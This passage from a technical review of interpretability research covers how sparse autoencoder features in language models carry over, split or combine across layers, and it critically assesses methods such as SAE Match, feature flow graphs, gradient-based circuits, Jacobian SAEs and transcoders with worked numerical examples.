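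Both parents can also be necessary when the downstream feature simply copies one of them. Suppose the second parent in the Estonia example fires mainly on "Estonia". Because Estonia is a Baltic country, the Baltic feature would be active on nearly all of the same tokens, and would therefore be necessary even if the downstream feature just copied the second parent. A linear formula with one term would be enough for such a copy, whereas a true AND of two rare and independent features is almost impossible to fit linearly.

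The same problem arises with OR gates, which Balcells and colleagues identify by a sufficiency of at least 0.999. Their example is a layer 1 feature for the word "Life". One of its parents fires on organisations with "Life" in their names, and the other on terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". Sufficiency shows that the downstream feature fires whenever either parent does, but not that the parents account for all of its activity. If each parent fired on 200 tokens and the "Life" feature on 10,000, the parents would cover at most 4% of its tokens.

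Features that fire together may have a common cause without influencing each other. To check for influence, Balcells and colleagues set one upstream feature to zero, add the SAE's reconstruction error back, and measure how much the downstream feature changes. They sample pairs across the whole range of each similarity measure. The average effect increases with similarity for all four measures, but the relation is weak, and weakest for Jaccard. One reason may be that two upstream features can each activate the same downstream feature, so removing either has little effect. Another may be that the researchers compare raw changes in activation, although the maximum activation varies widely between features.

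### Where dropped features go

A feature with no counterpart in the next layer may have left the residual stream, or the next SAE may have failed to represent it. Balcells and colleagues test the second explanation on features whose necessity is below 0.4 for every feature in the next layer. They project the next SAE's reconstruction error onto the missing feature's decoder direction. If the SAE had left the feature in its error, the projection would be larger on tokens where the feature fires strongly. They see no sign of this and suggest that the features no longer exist downstream, perhaps because they have split or merged.

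This check looks for the missing direction only in the error, but it could also be in the reconstruction. If the next SAE rebuilds the direction from two or three other features, the error won't contain it, although the information is still in the stream. Projecting the whole next-layer activation onto the direction would distinguish this case from one where the direction is gone. The selection rule can also count merged features as missing. If a later feature covers three equally common words, including "former", the upstream feature for "former" has a necessity of only 0.33 for that later feature. The rule can then count the upstream feature as missing even though the later feature fires every time the upstream one does.

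### One dictionary for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) train a single SAE on the residual stream of all layers, so they don't need to match features between layers. Each layer's activation is a separate training example, and the same dictionary entry can fire at one layer, several or all of them. In five Pythia models, this SAE leaves 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained with 32 active features, about as good as SAEs trained on one layer.

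Across 10 million tokens, most features fire at several layers, but on a single token a feature is often active at only one layer, and that layer can differ from token to token. This was unexpected because the residual stream preserves information by default, which suggests that a feature would stay on at later layers once it switched on.

To quantify this, they convert each feature's activations on a token into shares that add up to 1 over the layers, then compute the variance of the layer number, weighted by those shares. A feature that fires only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 8 on another has a variance of 0 on each token, but 9 when the two tokens are pooled with equal weight. Across models, the average variance of one feature over many tokens is 54% to 88% of the variance over all features. The average variance on a single token is about 1% to 10% of a feature's pooled variance.

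The second range looks more extreme than it is, because variance grows with the square of a run's length. A feature that is equally active at $w$ adjacent layers has a variance of $(w^2-1)/12$. In a 12-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers, the total variance is 11.9. If a feature's pooled variance is 70% of that, or 8.3, 10% of 8.3 corresponds to a run of about three layers and 1% to a run of one or two. Features in such a model would typically stay active for up to about three layers on a given token, which is still far fewer than one would expect from the residual stream alone.

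One possible cause is that the residual stream's coordinate system changes between layers. Lawson and colleagues test this with the tuned lens, a learned affine map that translates each layer's activations into terms closer to the last layer's. With the lens, a feature's activity on a single token is spread somewhat more across layers, but the overall pattern remains. They also find few pairs of decoder directions similar enough to be versions of the same feature for different layers.

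Competition between features could explain part of the result. Lawson and colleagues standardise each activation before encoding it, and they confirm that activations grow longer with depth. If an early block writes a vector that nothing later removes, and the activation then doubles in length, the vector's share of the standardised activation halves. Only 32 features can be active at once, so the vector's feature may no longer be among them. The dictionary would then have dropped the feature even though the vector is still in the residual stream, where later blocks can read it at half its former relative strength.

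A simpler test of how much of a dictionary carries over between layers is to apply an SAE trained at one layer to activations from others. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) does this with an SAE trained at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small.

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance unexplained | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.38 |

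One layer away, the SAE still explains 70% to 75% of the variance, compared with 86% at its own layer. This test and the co-activation study both used GPT-2 SAEs trained by Joseph Bloom, so their results can be compared. More than half of the features in GPT-2 have no near copy one layer later, yet an SAE from one layer explains most of the variance in the next. This could be because the next layer's SAE divides largely the same content differently, or because a few persistent directions hold most of the variance and the features that change hold little.

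Dorrell's main experiment supports the first explanation. He derives conditions that an optimally trained dictionary must satisfy. One is that no feature fires only when a second, broader feature is also active, as "labrador" would with "dog". Among 3,700 sufficiently active features of the layer 8 SAE, he finds no pair that violates this condition at layer 8. He does find violations at other layers, and more of them the farther the layer is from layer 8. A dictionary trained at one of those layers would therefore have to divide the content differently, for example by replacing "dog" with separate features for each breed.

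The second explanation is also realistic. In DINOv2, a vision transformer, one direction accounts for 96.2% of the variance in the activations for image patches. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs on that model have an FVU of 0.013 overall but 0.343 outside that direction. The two figures are consistent, since only 3.8% of the variance lies outside that direction and 0.343 × 3.8% is 0.013. An SAE can therefore have a nearly perfect overall FVU and still miss about a third of the variance outside one direction.

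The value of 1.38 at layer 10 means the moved SAE does worse than a constant prediction of that layer's mean. This can happen without every feature changing between layers 9 and 10, because the SAE's constant term $b_{\text{dec}}$ comes from layer 8, so a shift in the average activation adds to the error without adding to the variance in the denominator. A test that first corrects the mean and scale would separate such shifts from changes in the features.

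### Matching by direction

Comparing decoder directions does not require running the model. Balcells and colleagues briefly tried this comparison and found it unpromising, but two studies of Gemma 2 2B rely on it.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduce SAE Match, which pairs every feature at one layer with exactly one feature at another. It chooses the pairing $P$ that minimises the total squared distance between matched directions:

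$$\min_P \sum_i \bigl\lVert d_i^{\text{up}} - d_{P(i)}^{\text{down}}\bigr\rVert^2$$

For directions of length 1, this is the same as maximising the sum of their cosine similarities. Balagansky and colleagues usually include the encoder weights and biases in the matching too. Using only the decoders gives matches of about the same quality, but using only the encoders gives poor ones.

Threshold folding accounts for the growth of activations with depth. Feature $i$ in these SAEs has a JumpReLU threshold $\theta_i$. Folding divides the feature's encoder weights and bias by $\theta_i$, multiplies its decoder direction by $\theta_i$, and sets the new threshold to 1. The SAE's output is unchanged, but the length of a decoder direction now reflects how strongly the feature has to be present before it fires. For example, two features with identical directions and thresholds of 2 and 6 are now a squared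 distance of 16 apart. With thresholds of 2 and 2.5 and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance is only 1.25. Folding therefore favours pairs with similar thresholds, even if their directions differ somewhat.

Balagansky and colleagues judge the matches by asking a language model whether the descriptions of two paired features mean the same thing. Folding improves the results. Almost no pairs count as the same in the first layers, but the number rises after layer 10. When they follow features from layers 10, 12 and 20 onwards, the similarity in meaning declines gradually but remains substantial for about five layers. Chaining the pairings of adjacent layers works about as well as direct matching over short distances, but the results diverge over longer ones.

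The poor results in early layers may be due to differences in sparsity between the SAEs. The SAEs at layers 2, 3 and 4 have on average 141, 59 and 125 active features per token, so the 59 active at layer 3 can't include a separate counterpart for each of the 141 active at layer 2. When Balagansky and colleagues choose SAEs with more similar sparsity, the matched features explain noticeably more of the next layer's variance.

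Relying on descriptions adds another source of error. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) give each held-out SAE feature of Llama-3.1-8B the description of the most similar feature in their training set. A judge model rates these descriptions at 58.5 out of 100 for agreement with the held-out features' own descriptions. The most similar feature can come from the same layer, so the score doesn't measure how often features are copied between layers, but it suggests that the nearest direction is an imperfect guide to a feature's meaning.

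Balagansky and colleagues also use their matches to skip a layer. They encode the activation before the layer, reorder the features according to the matching, and decode them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this worsens the model's predictions only slightly. But a baseline that encodes and decodes the earlier activation with the earlier layer's SAE, without any matching, does at least as well. The result confirms that one layer changes the activation little, but it is not evidence that the matching captures how the features change.

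### Tracing a feature to the block that wrote it

A feature with no match in the previous layer's residual stream may still clearly come from the attention or MLP block in between. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) therefore compare each residual feature with three earlier dictionaries: the previous layer's residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. They record the feature's highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in each dictionary.

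| Best match in previous residual stream | Best match in MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried forward |
| High | High | Carried forward and changed by a block |
| Low | High | Newly written by a block |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

These categories depend on the cutoff for high similarity. At layer 7, for example, a particle physics feature has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature about data and measurement, and 0.30 to a residual feature about dark matter. Laptev and colleagues treat it as an existing feature that the MLP changed, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it would be classified as newly written. The 0.30 is still well above the similarity of about 0.08 that a random direction would have to its best match in a dictionary of this size.

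The categories were checked against real text by recording which of a feature's three closest matches were active on the same token. Matches with high similarity tend to be active together with the feature, but in the largest group of cases none of the three is active. The same feature can also fall into different groups on different tokens. For example, a feature that seems to come from attention alone on one token often has an active residual parent as well on another. A feature's origin therefore depends partly on the input, which agrees with the multi-layer SAE result that the same feature starts at different layers on different tokens.

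In Gemma, the share of features that come only from the previous residual stream rises after about layer 16, while the share from the MLP alone declines after layer 18. SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B show roughly the same pattern. Laptev and colleagues conclude that later layers create fewer new features. GPT-2 Small shows the opposite trend, with fewer features passing through in the later layers. The studies use different models, dictionaries and criteria, so we can't attribute the disagreement to any one of these or assume that either trend holds for transformers in general.

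Laptev and colleagues then remove an active predecessor's contribution from the activation and check whether the downstream feature switches off. Removing the closest match works better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so similarity in direction is somewhat informative about causal influence. Removing one predecessor has less effect when several are active, and in most cases the feature switches off only after all of them are removed. Sometimes it stays active even then, so its remaining inputs must come from features that the matching didn't find.

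Linking the matches from layer to layer gives a flow graph. These graphs can be used to steer the model, which means changing its output by adding or removing feature directions. In one test, the goal is to keep scientific concepts out of a text about theoretical physics, starting with ten physics features. Suppressing related features across several layers works better than suppressing only the original ten, and depends less on choosing the right strength. In tests that promote a theme, steering at several layers usually strengthens the theme but can make the text less coherent.

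The steering results are useful in practice but only indirect evidence about ancestry. The comparison changes both the number of features and how the analyst found them. A fairer control would use the same number of features on the same theme, but with no link in the flow graph. A more specific result is that the flow graph traces a layer 12 feature for London back to earlier-layer features for fashion, although its description doesn't mention fashion. Previous work had found that amplifying this London feature produces text about fashion and design.

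### Features with several parents

SAE Match uses a permutation to pair every feature in one layer with exactly one in another, so it can't represent a feature that combines several earlier ones. If the features for "former", "old" and "young" merge into one, only one of them can be paired with the result, and the other two are paired with whatever features are left. A completely new feature also has to be paired with some earlier feature. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one to one.

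Allowing several downstream features to share a parent helps with features that split. Comparing layers 14 and 15 of Gemma, Laptev and colleagues find that taking the most similar direction predicts the next layer better than the best permutation. But each downstream feature still has only one parent. If its direction is an equal sum of $k$ perpendicular upstream directions, its similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.71 for two parents and 0.50 for four. A single parent whose direction has rotated by 45 degrees also gives 0.71, so the best match alone can't distinguish an imperfect copy of one feature from an exact sum of two.

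In a flow graph, another particle physics feature at layer 17 has a similarity of 0.79 to an MLP feature about gauge theories and 0.48 to a residual feature from layer 16. If those two directions are perpendicular, they account for $0.79^2 + 0.48^2$, or 85%, of the squared length of the layer 17 feature's direction. Two terms would then nearly rebuild that direction, which is a strong result compared with what random directions would give.

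Laptev and colleagues call such cases linear circuits. The addition to the residual stream is linear in every transformer, so whether the layer 17 feature decomposes linearly into layer 16 features depends on how the MLP computed the gauge theory feature from its input. Comparing decoder directions gives no information about that computation.

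## Tests by intervention and by derivative

A regression can predict one feature from another almost perfectly even if neither affects the other. Suppose an early block detects the start of a quotation and writes two directions into the residual stream. An upstream feature A responds to the first direction, and a later block computes a downstream feature D from the second. A and D fire on the same tokens because they have a common cause, but deleting A leaves D unchanged. To find out whether A contributes to D, a researcher has to change A and run the rest of the network.

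### Changing one feature and measuring another

The simplest intervention rescales one feature's contribution to the activation. Multiplying $z_i$ by a factor $\alpha$ turns the activation into

$$h + (\alpha-1)\,z_i d_i$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 ablates the feature, removing its contribution. If a linear decomposition gives upstream feature $i$ the weight $w$, scaling its activation $z_i$ by $\alpha$ must change the downstream activation by $w(\alpha-1)z_i$. This change is linear in $\alpha$, and $w$ must be the same on every prompt.

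If $w = 0.5$ and $z_i = 4$, the downstream activation should fall by 1 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and by 2 when $\alpha$ is 0. If it has already fallen by 2 at $\alpha = 0.5$, the downstream feature has a threshold that ablation alone would have missed.

Ablation can also miss a real connection. Suppose D's activation is $\min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two upstream features, both equal to 1. Deleting either feature leaves D unchanged, but deleting both switches it off. The ablations by Laptev and colleagues suggested that such redundancy may be common.

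### Estimating effects from gradients

Because there are too many pairs of features to test one at a time, *Sparse Feature Circuits* estimates the effects from gradients. The method starts from two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric $m$, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The exact effect of a feature is the change in $m$ when a researcher runs the first prompt but sets the feature to the activation $z'$ that it has on the second. With $z$ for its original activation, the gradient estimate is

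$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\,(z'-z)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once.

The estimate can be badly wrong if there is a threshold between $z$ and $z'$. Suppose $m = \text{ReLU}(z-1)$. Lowering $z$ from 3 to 0 changes $m$ by −2, but the slope at 3 is 1, so the estimate is −3. Raising $z$ from 0 to 3 changes $m$ by +2, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope over several points between the two values. With ten points, the estimates become −1.8 and +2.1. In Pythia-70M, plain gradients are accurate for most features but underestimate effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses integrated gradients for its main experiments.

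The connection from an upstream feature $u$ to a downstream feature $d$ gets a similar score:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u'-u)$$

The middle factor is the local weight of $d$ on $u$. For an active downstream feature $j$ and an upstream feature $i$, it equals

$$e_j\cdot\frac{\partial h^{\text{down}}}{\partial h^{\text{up}}}\,d_i$$

If the blocks in between contributed nothing, the matrix of derivatives would be the identity, and the result would be the virtual weight $e_j\cdot d_i$. The derivative also includes routes through the attention and MLP blocks, but it depends on the prompt. For two features in neighbouring layers of the residual stream, the method subtracts the routes that pass through other nodes to avoid counting them twice.

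Each edge is therefore a local linear estimate. Averaging the scores over a dataset gives a useful ranking of connections, but the average isn't a weight in a linear decomposition. If the local weight is 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, it can average to 0 even though the connection matters on every prompt.

The resulting circuits for subject-verb agreement need fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while circuits made of neurons need about 1,500 to account for half of it. Both figures come from tests that left the first two layers intact, because early features respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences. A circuit small enough to annotate by hand can still leave out a lot, as in the paper's 86-node example for agreement across a relative clause, which recovers 21% of the performance.

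The same paper introduces SHIFT, which uses a circuit to edit a classifier. The classifier has to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women. The researchers found a circuit of 67 features and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. The table gives accuracy in percent on balanced data. "Gender" is how often the classifier predicts the profession that was paired with the person's gender in training, so 50% is ideal.

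| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT confirms that the selected features matter, but it removes whole features, so it doesn't test the weights between them. The researchers also ablated the 55 circuit features with the largest effects on gender accuracy. Profession accuracy was the same, but accuracy on the worst group was only 62.9%. One possible reason is that a ranking by individual effects ignores how features interact.

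### What passes through the reconstruction error

The SAEs in *Sparse Feature Circuits* leave 1% to 15% of an activation's variance in the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$, and the method gives each error its own node in the circuit. A strong edge from an error node to a downstream feature is evidence that the upstream dictionary lacks a direction, which a poor regression fit alone can't establish.

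Because $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$, raising a feature's activation would add a vector to $\hat h$ and subtract the same vector from $\varepsilon$, so nothing downstream would change. The method therefore holds $\varepsilon$ constant when it computes a feature's gradient.

Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupts the model and lowers the best performance that even a circuit with many features can reach. Removing the errors in attention and MLP outputs does less damage. This makes sense because a residual-stream error can contain information from every earlier layer, whereas an error in a block's output involves only what that block adds.

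An error node shows that something matters but doesn't identify it. The node is a whole vector, with 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M, and the paper warns against comparing circuits that contain such nodes with circuits of single neurons. Engels and colleagues found that earlier SAEs recover little of what a later one misses, so an analyst can't easily replace an error node with features from further upstream. In circuits from better SAEs, error nodes account for a smaller share of the effect, so part of the gap is due to the dictionaries.

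### Training features to have few connections

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies derivatives to the same setting as the Pythia-70M regressions, with one SAE on an MLP block's input and another on its output. The paper studies the function that decodes the upstream features, runs the MLP and encodes the MLP's output. This function is the untrained map that could have served as a baseline for those regressions, with the upstream reconstruction error set to zero.

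The Jacobian is the matrix of this function's derivatives. For an active upstream feature $i$ and an active downstream feature $j$, its entry is

$$J_{ji} = \frac{\partial z^{\text{down}}_j}{\partial z^{\text{up}}_i} = \sum_n (e_j\cdot w^{\text{out}}_n)\;\phi'(x_n)\;(w^{\text{in}}_n\cdot d_i)$$

where $x_n$ is the input to neuron $n$ and $\phi'$ is the slope of the neuron's nonlinear function. Only $\phi'(x_n)$ changes from token to token, so a connection has a constant weight if the neurons it uses keep the same slopes.

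Standard SAE training doesn't encourage these connections to be sparse. Farnik and colleagues therefore train both SAEs together and add a penalty to their reconstruction losses:

$$\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ji}|$$

A full Jacobian between two dictionaries of 32,768 features has over a billion entries per token. With TopK and $k = 32$, only 32 features are active on each side, so at most 1,024 entries are nonzero and the penalty takes little compute. In one test, training a pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

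The penalty greatly reduces the number of large derivatives. In Pythia-410M, the median feature pair has a mean absolute derivative of 0.0007, while one of the strongest pairs reaches 0.4. The researchers also compare norms of the Jacobian to check whether the penalty just shrinks every entry. The sum of absolute values falls while norms that depend mainly on a few large entries stay about the same, so the derivatives become more concentrated.

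At a moderate penalty, reconstruction and the model's predictions are only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs, and automated interpretability scores are similar. With $\lambda$ above about 1, quality deteriorates, almost entirely in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues do not establish why. Some of what an MLP writes may depend on many input features at once, and a strong penalty may cause the output dictionary to omit those parts.

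As a control, they repeat the experiment on transformers with randomly reset weights. With either kind of SAE, Jacobians are sparser in the trained models than in the reset ones, and the penalty makes a much larger difference in the trained models. The sparsity of the connections is therefore at least partly learned. The control concerns only sparsity, so it is not evidence that training makes the connections linear.

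### How linear the connections are

A derivative describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also vary one upstream feature over its normal range while holding the others fixed. Of 10,000 resulting curves, 88% are linear, 10% are linear above a threshold and constant below it, and 2% are neither. In a larger test on Pythia-410M, they subtract 1 from an upstream activation (the median activation is 2.5). In 97.7% of 10 million cases, the downstream feature changes by almost exactly as much as the derivative predicts. The linear share is higher with the Jacobian penalty than without it.

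Some of this linearity may be trivial, because most derivatives are close to zero and a nearly flat curve is linear whatever the block computes. The penalty makes more curves flat, which could partly explain why it raises the linear share. The test also samples only features that are already active, so it leaves out cases where an upstream change would switch a downstream feature on.

The strongest connections are more informative. One links two features that both fire on tokens such as "isn" and "didn", just before the "'t" of a negative contraction. In a text that ends in "someone to come along who isn", the derivative is 0.395, the upstream activation is 16.8 and the downstream activation is 5.7. If the relation is linear down to zero, the upstream feature contributes 6.6, more than the whole downstream activation, and other inputs subtract a net 0.9. The MLP is apparently rewriting a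 concept that was already in the residual stream.

The derivative can be large even when the upstream feature contributes little. For a pair of features whose top examples all contain the word "there", the derivative is about 0.33. In one of these examples, the upstream activation never exceeds 0.57, while the downstream feature reaches 4.7. The upstream feature therefore supplies at most 0.19 of the 4.7, or 4%.

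It is also unclear whether these results carry over to newer models. The Pythia models use ungated MLP blocks, while most recent language models use gated ones, which multiply two functions of the input. If an upstream feature affects both factors, its effect can grow with the square of the feature's activation.

### A constant slope without a constant weight

The most important limit of the curve test is that it varies one feature at a time. Suppose $a$ is the strength of a feature for the word "bank", between 0 and 5, and $b$ is 1 in texts about rivers and 0 elsewhere. A downstream feature for riverbanks computes

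$$y = \text{ReLU}(a + 5b - 5)$$

When $b = 1$, $y$ equals $a$, so the slope is 1. When $b = 0$, $y$ is 0, so the slope is 0. Each curve is a straight line, but no single weight on $a$ is right in both contexts.

A regression would not reveal the problem. For four tokens on which $a$ is 2 or 4 and $b$ is 0 or 1, the best affine fit to $y$ is $0.5a + 3b - 1.5$, with an $R^2$ of 0.91. The table compares the true change in $y$ from ablating $a$ with the change this fit predicts.

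| a | b | y | True change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The fit gets every ablation wrong. The curve test samples only active features, so it would exclude the tokens where $b = 0$, find a slope of 1, and classify the relation as linear.

Testing whether a weight is fixed requires comparing the derivative for the same feature pair across tokens. Farnik and colleagues report the statistics needed for this comparison for three models, each at one layer.

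| Model | Median of mean absolute derivative | Median standard deviation across tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.0087 | 0.0022 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.0045 | 0.0011 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.00068 | 0.00026 | 0.38 |

The ratios suggest that a typical weight varies by a quarter to two fifths of its size. This is too much for a strict linear decomposition, but a fixed weight is still a fair approximation. The evidence is limited because the median pair is active together on only two to six tokens, and the statistics again exclude tokens where either feature is off.

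### Grammatical number in Pythia-70M

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) test connections between features with full-size interventions. They train SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs of Pythia-70M, on its embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors, and on its unembedding matrix, which converts final vectors into token scores. They then trace how a plural subject leads to a plural verb in sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees…".

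For each pair of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, they take an upstream feature $U$ in the plural sentence and set it to its value from the singular one. With subscripts for the two sentences, the strength of the connection to a downstream feature $D$ is

$$\frac{D_{\text{plural, with singular } U} - D_{\text{plural}}}{D_{\text{singular}} - D_{\text{plural}}}$$

A strength of 1 means that the swap moves $D$ all the way to its singular value. The reverse swap, which gives $U$ its plural value in the singular sentence, has its own strength. These two numbers provide a test of linearity. If $D = wU + r$, where $r$ doesn't depend on $U$, both strengths equal

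$$\frac{w\,(U_{\text{singular}} - U_{\text{plural}})}{D_{\text{singular}} - D_{\text{plural}}}$$

One connection runs from a plural feature at the subject noun, in the first MLP block, to a feature at the final token, in the last attention block. The second feature helps to select plural verbs. The connection's average strength is 0.75 when the plural sentence is made singular and lower for the reverse swap, a difference that a fixed weight can't produce.

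The direct effects on the verb are even more lopsided. Eight plural features in the embedding have strengths of 0.20 to 0.64 when set to their singular values, summing to 3.6, but only 0.03 to 0.21 in the other direction, summing to 0.79. An AND would behave this way, since removing one input is enough to break it but adding one input achieves little. Overlapping feature directions could push a sum above 1 even in a linear system, but they would raise both sums equally. Part of the difference may come from the verb score, which includes penalties that depend on the intervention. The imbalance is reversed in Llama 3.1 8B, where the main plural feature has strengths of 0.46 and 0.69 on the same kind of sentence.

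Information about grammatical number reaches the final token by two routes. In one, attention carries it directly from the subject. In the other, it passes through the word after the subject, such as "that", where a singular and a plural feature have opposite effects on a later plural-verb feature. There, a plural noun suppresses the singular feature, which would otherwise suppress the plural-verb feature. A single weight from noun to verb would be positive and would hide this suppression. Both routes cross token positions, so a linear formula that used only features at the final token would leave out the source of the information.

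Gradients did not reliably predict these effects. When Solinsky and Pakhomov selected the 60 candidates with the strongest gradients, they found three plural features for sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject, but only one of the three for verbs inside a relative clause. Full-size interventions later showed that the other two also had strong effects there. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the gradient search missed important embedding features that the researchers found by testing every embedding feature.

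An intervention can also suggest a connection that the model doesn't use. One MLP feature strongly promotes plural verbs when the researchers add it at the final token. On unmodified text, however, it follows the grammatical number of the noun inside the relative clause, not the main subject, so the model doesn't use it for this long-distance agreement. To establish a connection, a researcher needs to show both that changing the feature has an effect and that the feature takes suitable values on unmodified text.

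### Whether effects on the output add up

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* examines the related question of whether the effects of several features on the model's output add up. For each prompt, it takes the 16 most active features at one token and samples 384 subsets of them to keep, removing the others of the 16 each time. Everything else in the activation stays fixed, including the reconstruction error. The measured output is a score such as the correct verb's logit minus the incorrect verb's.

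A first-order model predicts this response from a constant and one coefficient per feature. The first-order residual is the share of the response's variance that the model does not explain. A second-order model adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs of features. Both models are fit on 256 subsets and tested on the other 128.

Each feature is present in half of the subsets, so the design isn't biased by how rarely features fire in natural text. A response that was a pure AND or OR of two features would have a first-order residual of 1/3. Across three models and six behaviours, the median residual is between 0.015 and 0.082. Individual effects therefore explain most of the response, but adding pairwise effects raises the average rank correlation between predicted and actual responses from 0.978 to 0.996.

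For comparison, the researchers replace the 16 feature contributions with random mixtures that span the same subspace and have the same sum. SAE features have the lower median residual in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, and in all 33 comparisons across layers. The difference can be large, as with subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B (0.022 for SAE features against 0.120 for the mixtures), or negligible, as with number comparison in the same model (0.065 against 0.066). Part of the advantage may come from the intervention itself, because keeping a subset of the mixtures can make a feature's activation negative or larger than it was originally, while removing whole features never does.

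Additive effects on the output don't imply that downstream features are linear in upstream ones. Suppose two upstream features, $a$ and $b$, are each 0 or 1, one downstream feature computes their AND, and another computes their OR. Neither downstream feature is a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$. But the AND and the OR always add up to $a + b$, so if both raise a logit equally, the first-order residual is exactly zero.

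Effects are much less additive when researchers steer a model by adding directions that were not already active. With 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B, first-order terms leave a residual of 0.64 for accuracy on exam questions, and including pairwise terms reduces it to 0.39. Accuracy depends on which answer scores highest, so some of this nonlinearity comes from the measure itself.

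The residual falls with depth in eight of nine comparisons between an early and a late layer. For a simple copying task in Gemma 3 4B, it drops from 0.11 at layer 9 to 0.012 at layer 29. The exception is the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, where it rises from 0.20 to 0.26. The random mixtures also improve with depth in eight of nine comparisons, probably because fewer nonlinear blocks remain between a later layer and the output. The trend is therefore weak evidence that deeper features are easier to combine, and it is not direct evidence about whether they decompose linearly into earlier ones.

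## Replacement models in which features combine linearly by design

The model's own MLP blocks lie between two SAEs, and the weight of a connection through them can change from one input to the next. In another approach, researchers replace these blocks with a sparse network trained to imitate them, then study the connections inside that network. Features in this replacement model combine linearly up to a threshold by design. Only experiments can show whether the replacement behaves like the original and whether it reaches its outputs by the same steps.

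### Transcoders

The first detailed study of transcoders came from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder has the encoder and decoder formulas of an SAE with a ReLU. It reads the input $x$ of an MLP block, but its output $\text{TC}(x)$ has to match the block's output instead of $x$. With $z$ for the feature activations, training minimises

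$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

A transcoder is therefore an MLP with one hidden layer, much wider than the original and with few hidden units active at a time.

Dunefsky and colleagues explain the motivation with a feature for Polish surnames. An intervention on one prompt might show that this feature, before an MLP block, activates another feature after it. That result wouldn't establish whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without activating it. The effect passes through many neurons whose slopes depend on the rest of the input.

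The nonlinear step in a transcoder is the ReLU applied to each feature's pre-activation. The feature then adds its activation times a fixed dot product, the virtual weight, to the pre-activation of a later transcoder feature through the residual stream. Between features of two SAEs, that product leaves out the earlier feature's effects through the MLP blocks in between. If every MLP block has a transcoder, these effects also pass through transcoder features, so every route through the blocks is a chain of fixed weights and thresholds.

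The network is still nonlinear, since a transcoder feature can compute $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, a logical AND. A wide enough ReLU network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, so it isn't surprising that some transcoder can imitate an MLP. The result is informative if a few active features and a few connections are enough to do this.

On GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, replacing an MLP with a transcoder harmed the model's predictions no more than using an equally sparse SAE on the MLP's output. The SAE's task is easier, since it receives the output it must reconstruct, while the transcoder must compute that output from the MLP's input. However, Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate for transcoders and used the same one for SAEs. In a blind rating of 50 features of each kind, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

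They also tested whether they could infer what a feature does from its connections. In nine case studies, they picked random features in the ninth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and tried to work out what activates them without looking at any text. They could use weights, activations and attention, and could identify a first-layer feature by multiplying its encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature, they traced the connections to a semicolon at the current token and to a year, a surname and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations, and the text that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The blind procedure keeps researchers from fitting an explanation to a known answer, but nine cases worked by hand can't establish how often it would succeed.

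The best quantitative evidence comes from prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 Small has to continue with a later year. MLP block 10 does much of the computation for this task. When Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the features or neurons that vary most across such prompts, small sets of transcoder features performed better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature then reduced performance sharply, because it raises the scores of all years about equally. The most important features each fire on a range of years and promote the years that follow. A small set of features recovers most of the model's performance on the task, but even the full transcoder doesn't recover all of it.

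### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

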